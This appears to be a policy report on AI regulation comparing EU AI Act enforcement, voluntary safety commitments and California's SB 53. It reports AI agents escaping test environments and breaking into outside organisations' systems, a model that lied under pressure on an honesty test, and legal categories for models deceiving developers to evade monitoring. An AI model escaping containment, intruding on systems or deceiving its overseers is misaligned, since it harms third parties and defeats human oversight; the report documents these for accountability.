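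The next round of questions followed two incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

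Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission before telling the public, The Indian Express reported. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, but it relied on a Euronews account that Constantin's own outlet had not verified.

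On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies more questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was partly because the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected Europe, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

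By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. That is the first of the Act's four steps, although several outlets had been calling the matter an investigation since October, in the ordinary sense of the word. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

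OpenAI and Anthropic, the first companies publicly known to face questions under the Act over specific incidents, have both signed the Code in full. The best-known company to refuse was not among them. The incidents would have drawn scrutiny whether or not the companies had signed, but the questioning shows that the Commission's promise of "increased trust" has limits. Signing may even lead to more pointed questions, because the AI Office can compare what a signatory did after an incident with the reporting deadlines it accepted.

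### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence that does not depend on the Code. The Act regulates models that a provider has placed on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. The Act also excludes such work from its scope in another article. The agents were being tested when they escaped, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover what happened.

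A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which reported the statement, called this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

The Act gives the official's reading some support. It defines systemic risk partly by a model's significant impact on the Union market, including through foreseeable harm to public safety, and an agent that breaks into other companies' systems fits that description fairly well. But the exemption depends on whether the provider has released the model, not on the kind of risk it poses, and an escape is not obviously a release. If the drafters had meant the exemption to lapse when a test went wrong, they could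 have written that.

The Commission has other arguments. According to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, except for models with systemic risk. A company that already used an unreleased frontier model in its daily work might therefore owe the full set of duties for it, although a test is harder to describe as putting a system into service. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

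Whether the argument works may also depend on the model. The exemption covers work before a model reaches the market, so a company would struggle to invoke it for tests on a model that customers were already using. ECO reported that the Commission wants to know which models were behind the incidents, and this may be one reason why.

If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover a dangerous experiment inside a company, whether or not the company signed, at least until the model goes on sale.

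### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no Commission request, evaluation or proceeding under the AI Act aimed at Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*).

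The Commission does not publish its lists of recipients, so the absence of names is weak evidence that it has left these companies alone. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which could easily include Meta or a company like DeepSeek. On 9 October, in an address to the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, she listed Meta and Google DeepMind alongside OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had lost control of agents, according to Punto Informatico. No formal questions to Meta about this are publicly known.

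Describing the August requests in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the Act itself obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. That remark may matter more to Meta than anything the Commission has done so far. Article 55 does not explicitly require outside testing, so such testing is the best example of what Meta called going beyond the Act. Virkkunen was talking to journalists, not setting out a legal position. But if the AI Office reads Article 55 as she does, refusing to sign has not freed Meta from outside testing, and the company would have to convince the Commission, or eventually a court, that its own testing is good enough.

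## Did the companies that signed keep their promises?

Companies that signed the Code send most of their paperwork to the AI Office, so outsiders can't easily tell how well they follow the Code. The White House and Seoul commitments are easier to check, and researchers have checked both. The results also matter for the debate over SB 53, whose supporters argue that it mostly turns what developers already do voluntarily into a legal duty. That can only be right if most developers were already doing it.

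### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues graded all sixteen White House signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or includes its AI systems in its bug bounty programme. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which don't define, for example, what a company must do to protect children or advance privacy.

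The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed more than fifteen months before it.

The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, which a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards. The average here was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, Apple and Nvidia. (The paper's detailed score table gives Palantir full marks on this commitment, while its text gives the company none. Full marks would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero, and the commitment would still rank last.)

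A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences to potential attackers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points for security, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

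High scores need similar caution. The companies' best average was 92%, for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them got those points automatically because they didn't make audio or image models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

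For laws like SB 53, the most useful indicators are those on public reporting. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. So at the end of 2024, publishing safety results was common practice for a few large developers but not for the industry as a whole. Some of the other eleven hardly build models of their own, however, so it matters less that they didn't report.

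The scores also don't show that the commitments changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better.

### Where Meta ranks

Meta scored 67%, level with Amazon and behind only four companies. These six all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models. The other ten companies averaged 41%. IBM and Cohere, which signed the whole EU Code that Meta refused, scored 53% and 43%.

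Along with these scores, the table shows whether each company had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and whether it has signed the Code.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Safety framework by December 2025 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Signed in full |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Refused |
| IBM | 53% | No | Signed in full |
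| Nvidia | 50% | Yes | Not signed |
| Cohere | 43% | Yes | Signed in full |
| Mistral AI | Not a signatory | No | Signed in full |
| xAI | Not a signatory | Yes | Safety chapter only |

Meta lags only in the last column. The White House score is a loose measure of safety, because a company could earn points for research on climate change or for training workers. But Meta also earned points that bear directly on severe risks, for testing its models with its own staff and outsiders and for reporting safety evaluations. It published more about safety than most of the companies that signed, so calling it a laggard on this evidence can only mean that it resists regulators.

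### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, announced its grades for the sixteen original signatories. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and six of the sixteen got an F. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

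The ten included Meta, which had published a framework. The Midas Project graded what the documents contained as well as whether they existed, so its grades depend more on the grader's judgement than Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no indicators do. It found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

METR counts only whether a company has published a framework for severe risks. By December 2025, twenty companies had joined the commitments and twelve of them had published one. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. It found nothing from the remaining six, which include Mistral AI and three Chinese developers, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.ai.

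Extra time made little difference. An earlier copy of METR's list, from when xAI had published only a draft, already has eleven entries. xAI later finished its framework, and Nvidia published one. The total was still twelve in March 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

Twelve out of twenty is a modest rate for a promise made to two governments, but the twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, so the practice was close to universal among the largest American developers. Mistral AI and the Chinese companies are the more important gaps. Mistral AI may have written a framework that the public hasn't seen, because the Code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to send one to the AI Office.

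xAI met the deadline, more or less, with an unfinished document. In its draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) explained that the framework would apply to "future models not currently in development", which excluded every version of Grok that people were then using. The draft lists the tests that xAI might run but mostly leaves the limits blank. On a test of practical virology, for instance, the limit is "X%", with 15% as an example.

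xAI promised an updated version within three months. The Midas Project took that to mean 10 May, and xAI missed the date, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. xAI dated the finished framework 20 August 2025, half a year after the draft.

### Models that came before their safety reports

xAI had released its model Grok 4 in July 2025, while the framework was still a draft, and Fortune (2025) reported that it came without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break from industry best practice. Marks works for a competitor, but xAI had itself endorsed public reporting as a best practice when it signed the Seoul commitments. His complaint is also some evidence that a norm existed, since by then people in the industry expected a report and noticed when a major developer left it out.

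Soon after xAI finished its framework, it released a model that exceeded one of the framework's limits. The limit was based on MASK, a test of honesty that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, Gallagher writes that xAI had ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on this test. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time.

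xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher thinks that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it carries out tasks on its own. The framework does give xAI some room for its answer, because it describes the thresholds as ones that the company "may utilize". But a limit that the company can set aside for a whole kind of model after testing it tells the public little about what the company will release.

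In a later case, outsiders could not tell which model a report covered. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The update appeared to meet the threshold in Google's own framework, which requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

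When The Midas Project asked, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along, and that for seven days the public had a frontier model with only a report on its predecessor.

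Her inference is plausible but unproven, because only Google knows which model the product used. The extra tests may well have been thorough. If so, Google kept its promise to evaluate the model, and the fault was that nobody outside the company could read the results when the model came out.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The companies in these cases did less than they had promised, whereas Anthropic changed its promise. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards before going further, and it would pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge to pause.

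Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

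Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models came near the thresholds, but governments mostly had not. Some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels may also be impossible for any single company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report on the security of model weights, which describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

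Competition makes each of these problems worse. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, it could no longer do safety research at the frontier, and the world would be no safer.

Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was that the old policy put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models had not reached a threshold, because reaching one could force a ruinous slowdown. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky doesn't believe the company gave in to this pressure. But his admission raises a serious concern about any framework in which the company that would have to pause also interprets the test results.

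The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The old policy would have required protection of model weights against theft by states at a higher level, but this is now a recommendation to the industry. The new policy adds a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not regard as hard commitments. It also adds a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models that the company uses only internally.

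Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In their account, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others lagged, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

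The two researchers still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have been a scandal and might have brought in regulators. A pause would have shown the world that a leading developer was frightened by its own results. Neither would happen if Anthropic published a Risk Report in which it judged the risk too high but defended going ahead. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the added transparency. They ask why Anthropic doesn't campaign harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action can work.

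They still came round to a fairly favourable view. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they think it is better for the company to admit that it wouldn't than to keep a promise it would not carry out. Gallagher is harsher. She cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", and she regards the new version as proof that they were right.

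Williams and Freund are probably right that the pledge would not have stopped Anthropic under heavy competition, but it did give outsiders an explicit standard to hold the company to. Now Anthropic sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to black out in the reports. The policy requires an independent review only in narrow circumstances.

Anthropic did not break the commitment it made at Seoul by doing this. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, signatories may change course if they explain why publicly, even on the paragraph about halting development, and Anthropic explained itself at length. Google had reserved similar freedom a year earlier by writing in its own framework that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on what other developers did.

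Anthropic's list of versions shows three further updates to the policy by the end of May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* also lists an undated version 3.4. Anthropic had made only three updates in the two and a half years before version 3.0. It publishes a marked-up comparison with most new versions, so readers can at least see what has changed.

### What was common practice by late 2025

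By the end of 2025, nearly all the large American developers had published a safety framework, and usually published a report with a major new model. These were real practices that a law could codify, but publishing the documents didn't necessarily commit a company to much.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, through an earlier proposal by one of the researchers. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for the version that still had the pause pledge, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria set a high standard, based on decades of practice in other industries, and the researchers accept that a young field will fall short of it. They also scored only what companies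 had written down, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

Outside verification was rare. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but it counted statements of intent. Stelling and colleagues looked for specific arrangements, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero even on internal audit, which requires no outsider. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk.

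By METR's count, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered the protection of model weights. The count shows only that a framework covers the subject. In its draft, for example, xAI promised security good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing Grok, but didn't say how. Wang and colleagues had given eleven zeros for the same subject a year earlier. The two results are hard to compare because the groups of companies differ, and several frameworks came out after Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence.

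Fixed limits were the rarest. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable", and they tended to write that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development. Such wording makes it nearly impossible to show that a company has broken its own rules. xAI was an exception because it set a numerical limit on a named test, MASK, which allowed The Midas Project to show within months that a model had exceeded it.

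## How much of SB 53 was already common practice?

Most large American developers already published a safety framework, and a report with each major model, before SB 53 made both legal duties. The Act's other duties had much less precedent. In the findings at the start of the Act, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

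### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was the second attempt by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, to regulate the most powerful models. His first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have safeguards in place before they trained a model, including a way to shut it down completely. It would also have made developers hire independent auditors and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

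*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces much of Governor Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he commissioned a group of experts to propose rules based on evidence.

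Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published its report in June 2025. The report favoured transparency about risks and safeguards, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. Wiener built SB 53 on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

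By then SB 53 had itself become narrower. The Assembly committee lists the changes that legislators made to meet objections, among them:

- They removed independent audits, which an earlier draft would have required from 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
- They raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million.
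- They made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential instead of public.
- They limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases where somebody actually comes to harm.
- They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

SB 1047 would have been far more expensive to break. Its maximum penalties were 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that took $100 million of computing, that would have been up to $10 million and then up to $30 million.

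Most of the requirements that legislators dropped were also far from what companies were doing. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks had nothing specific even about internal audits, so a duty to hire outside auditors would have required most developers to do something new. The cuts brought SB 53 closer to common practice than the earlier drafts were.

### The duties and what came before them

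Some of the Act's duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Others apply only to large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty under SB 53 | What leading developers did before | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year (large developers) | Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | A fixed list of ten subjects, and a public justification within 30 days of any material change |
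| Follow the framework (large developers) | Companies promised to, and judged for themselves whether they had | The state can sue, for up to $1 million per violation |
| Publish a transparency report by the time a model is released (all; results of risk assessments from large developers only) | Large American developers usually published one with a major model, though xAI released Grok 4 without one | A deadline and minimum contents |
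| Send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months (large developers) | Companies had made general promises to share information with governments | A regular, confidential report to a named office |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (all) | Signatories of the EU Code with systemic-risk models had promised to report serious incidents to the AI Office | A duty in an American state that doesn't depend on a signature |
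| Protect whistleblowers (all) and give them an anonymous internal channel (large developers) | California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct | Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and rules for handling reports |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (all) or about following the framework (large developers) | General laws against deceptive business practices applied | A specific ban, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith |

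Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the legislature in a letter that these requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches, and gave safety frameworks and system cards as examples. The claim holds up well for those examples. But the requirements listed in the letter also included incident reports to the state, summaries of internal risk and whistleblower protections, and the letter contained no evidence that other companies had these in any comparable form. After the law passed, Anthropic made the more careful claim that "those types of transparency practices" were becoming mandatory.

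### A framework with no required safeguards

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. They include its thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company. These requirements are limited by the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

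Within those limits, each company chooses its own standards. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law doesn't specify the methods, but a company has to follow the ones it writes down. (Singer was a lead writer of the expert report on which the law draws.) One company could set its threshold at a model that helps novices make a known pathogen, and another at a model that helps experts design a new one. Both could comply, although the second would tolerate much more dangerous models before it acted.

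Similarly, SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to third-party assessment and to disclose in each transparency report how much outsiders took part, even if they hardly did. The Act doesn't require the developer to involve them, whereas the EU Code generally does.

SB 53 gives frameworks a firmer scope than they used to have. Meta's earlier framework, like the Seoul commitments, covered only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that fell behind could argue that its own policy didn't cover its latest model. SB 53 instead sets a fixed computing threshold, so a developer above it stays covered even if a competitor overtakes it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 would not satisfy the Act either, because it covered only future models, and the Act requires a framework to apply to the developer's frontier models.

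### What it means that the state can sue

Before SB 53, a company that broke its own framework risked criticism. Now it can also be sued, though only by the Attorney General. xAI, for example, released a model that exceeded the honesty limit in its own framework. If it did the same today with a model above the compute threshold, the state could claim that xAI had failed to comply with that framework. xAI would presumably cite the framework's loose wording, and a court would have to decide whether the limit was a commitment.

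Under SB 53, a company can change a commitment it no longer likes, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It needs no one's approval, and the justification doesn't have to be good. The Seoul commitments gave companies much the same freedom, but SB 53 adds the deadline and a penalty for failing to publish.

Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and similar laws, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary document about what best practice should be. The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped two months later was in the voluntary document. The state could still act if a company lied about a voluntary policy, because the ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic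 risk. But a sincere promise that a company later abandons is not obviously a false statement.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies most likely to pay it. Meta takes in that much revenue in under three minutes, and its maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is about 6,000 times higher. The penalty under SB 53 depends on how severe the violation is, and the law doesn't explain how to count violations. A report published 60 days late could be one violation or, on an aggressive reading, many. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes, but legislators did not add this grace period.

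### Reports at release

The basic transparency report covers information that most companies would put in their product documentation anyway: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. Developers can publish this information in a system card instead of a separate report.

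According to the Assembly committee, system cards varied so widely in detail that some models could look safer than others only because their developers reported differently. The Act does little to make risk assessments more comparable, because it requires summaries without specifying the tests or the format. Its biggest change is to when developers must report. A large developer that released a new frontier model without a safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now break the law on the day of release.

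It is less clear whether an update like Google's Deep Think update of February 2026 would need a new report. The Act requires one for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. Google would therefore have considerable say in whether its own update qualified.

Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold similar material without these conditions.

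### Reports to the state

A company may use a powerful model for months before it sells access to anyone, and a transparency report published at release comes too late to warn of any danger in that period. The Act therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will not be able to check them as researchers checked the voluntary promises.

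The duty to report incidents sounds broader than it is. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

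SB 53 would not require a developer to report that a foreign government had stolen a frontier model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt as a result. Only deception by a model is reportable without harm, and the developer has to judge whether the deception shows a materially higher risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins call this a high bar and warn that governments may learn less than they need about emerging dangers.

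Developers normally have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The Assembly committee explains that the report to the Office is still due within the 15 days. Since most reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened, the 24-hour limit will mainly matter when the danger is continuing.

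OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other signatories of the full EU Code had already accepted tighter reporting deadlines in Europe for some incidents. For them, SB 53 mostly means reporting the worst incidents to a second government. It changes more for Meta, which never accepted the Code's deadlines. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

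### Whistleblowers

California's existing law protects employees who report illegal conduct. The expert report noted that such laws leave a gap, because releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy can be dangerous without being illegal. SB 53 closes this gap in two ways. It protects employees who report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. It also makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework, so an employee who reports a violation is reporting illegal conduct.

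The new protection belongs only to "covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who stumbled on the same danger would not qualify. That engineer could still rely on the older law to report a violation of SB 53, as the Act expressly confirms. Contractors, who may include the people a company hires to attack its models in tests, are not covered. (The Future of Privacy Forum lists them as protected, but the definition in the final text covers employees only.)

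SB 53 also strengthens covered employees' position in court. If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, withholding a report from anyone accused in it.

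Industry groups argued that existing law was enough and that special rules for one sector would cause confusion. The laws do overlap, particularly now that violating a framework is illegal. But the older law would not help an employee who saw a danger the framework didn't anticipate. That situation seems likely, since AI companies admit they don't yet know how to measure the risks.

### Whom the law covers

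SB 53 applies to a company, whatever its revenue, only if it has trained or started to train a frontier model, meaning one that uses more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first notable model to pass this threshold, in February 2025. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Companies seldom publish how much compute they use, so outsiders often have to estimate whether the Act applies.

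**Meta**'s revenue is about 400 times the Act's threshold. It is less clear whether Meta meets the compute test, which covers any company that has started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's large model of 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Its preliminary estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, made while that model was still in training, is 5.2 × 10^25. Both are below the threshold, the second by about half. No comparable estimate is public for Muse Spark, the model Meta released in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta claimed that its new methods could match the earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing, but that comparison doesn't give the total for Muse Spark. Meta also described Muse Spark as the first step towards larger models. If it has started training one above 10^26, the Act may already apply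 to Meta, even if no model it has released is that large.

Meta's documents suggest that it expects to be covered. The company updated its framework on the day it released Muse Spark, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to assess the catastrophic risk of internal use and give "relevant authorities" a summary. It also promises an anonymous channel for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase taken from the Act. Meta may also have had other laws in mind, and it doesn't concede that it has a frontier model as California defines the term. Still, Meta is most likely a large frontier developer and owes every duty in the table. If all its models, including those in training, were below the threshold, it would owe none of those duties.

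**xAI** is the clearest case. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok-3 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, roughly five times the threshold. The Act counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that are under the same control. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal* (2026), and had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). So xAI would count as large even if Grok had earned very little. xAI must meet all the Act's duties, including transparency reports, although it refused to sign the EU Code's transparency chapter.

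**DeepSeek**, the Chinese developer, appears to be well outside. A standard rule of thumb puts the computing for a training run at six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters at a time, and SemiAnalysis gives the training data as more than 32 trillion tokens. That makes

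6 × (49 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations,

or about a tenth of the threshold. The estimate leaves out later training, but that would have to use about nine times as much computing as the main run to make up the difference. DeepSeek's revenue therefore doesn't matter, and it doesn't even have to report a critical safety incident.

The Act's definitions contain no test of nationality, so DeepSeek is not excluded for being Chinese. Alibaba would easily meet the revenue threshold, and the Act would cover it if it trained a large enough model, though collecting a penalty from a company with few assets in California could be difficult. DeepSeek's exclusion also doesn't mean that its models are safe. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite tests by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which earlier DeepSeek models were much easier to hijack or prompt into ignoring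 their safeguards than models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

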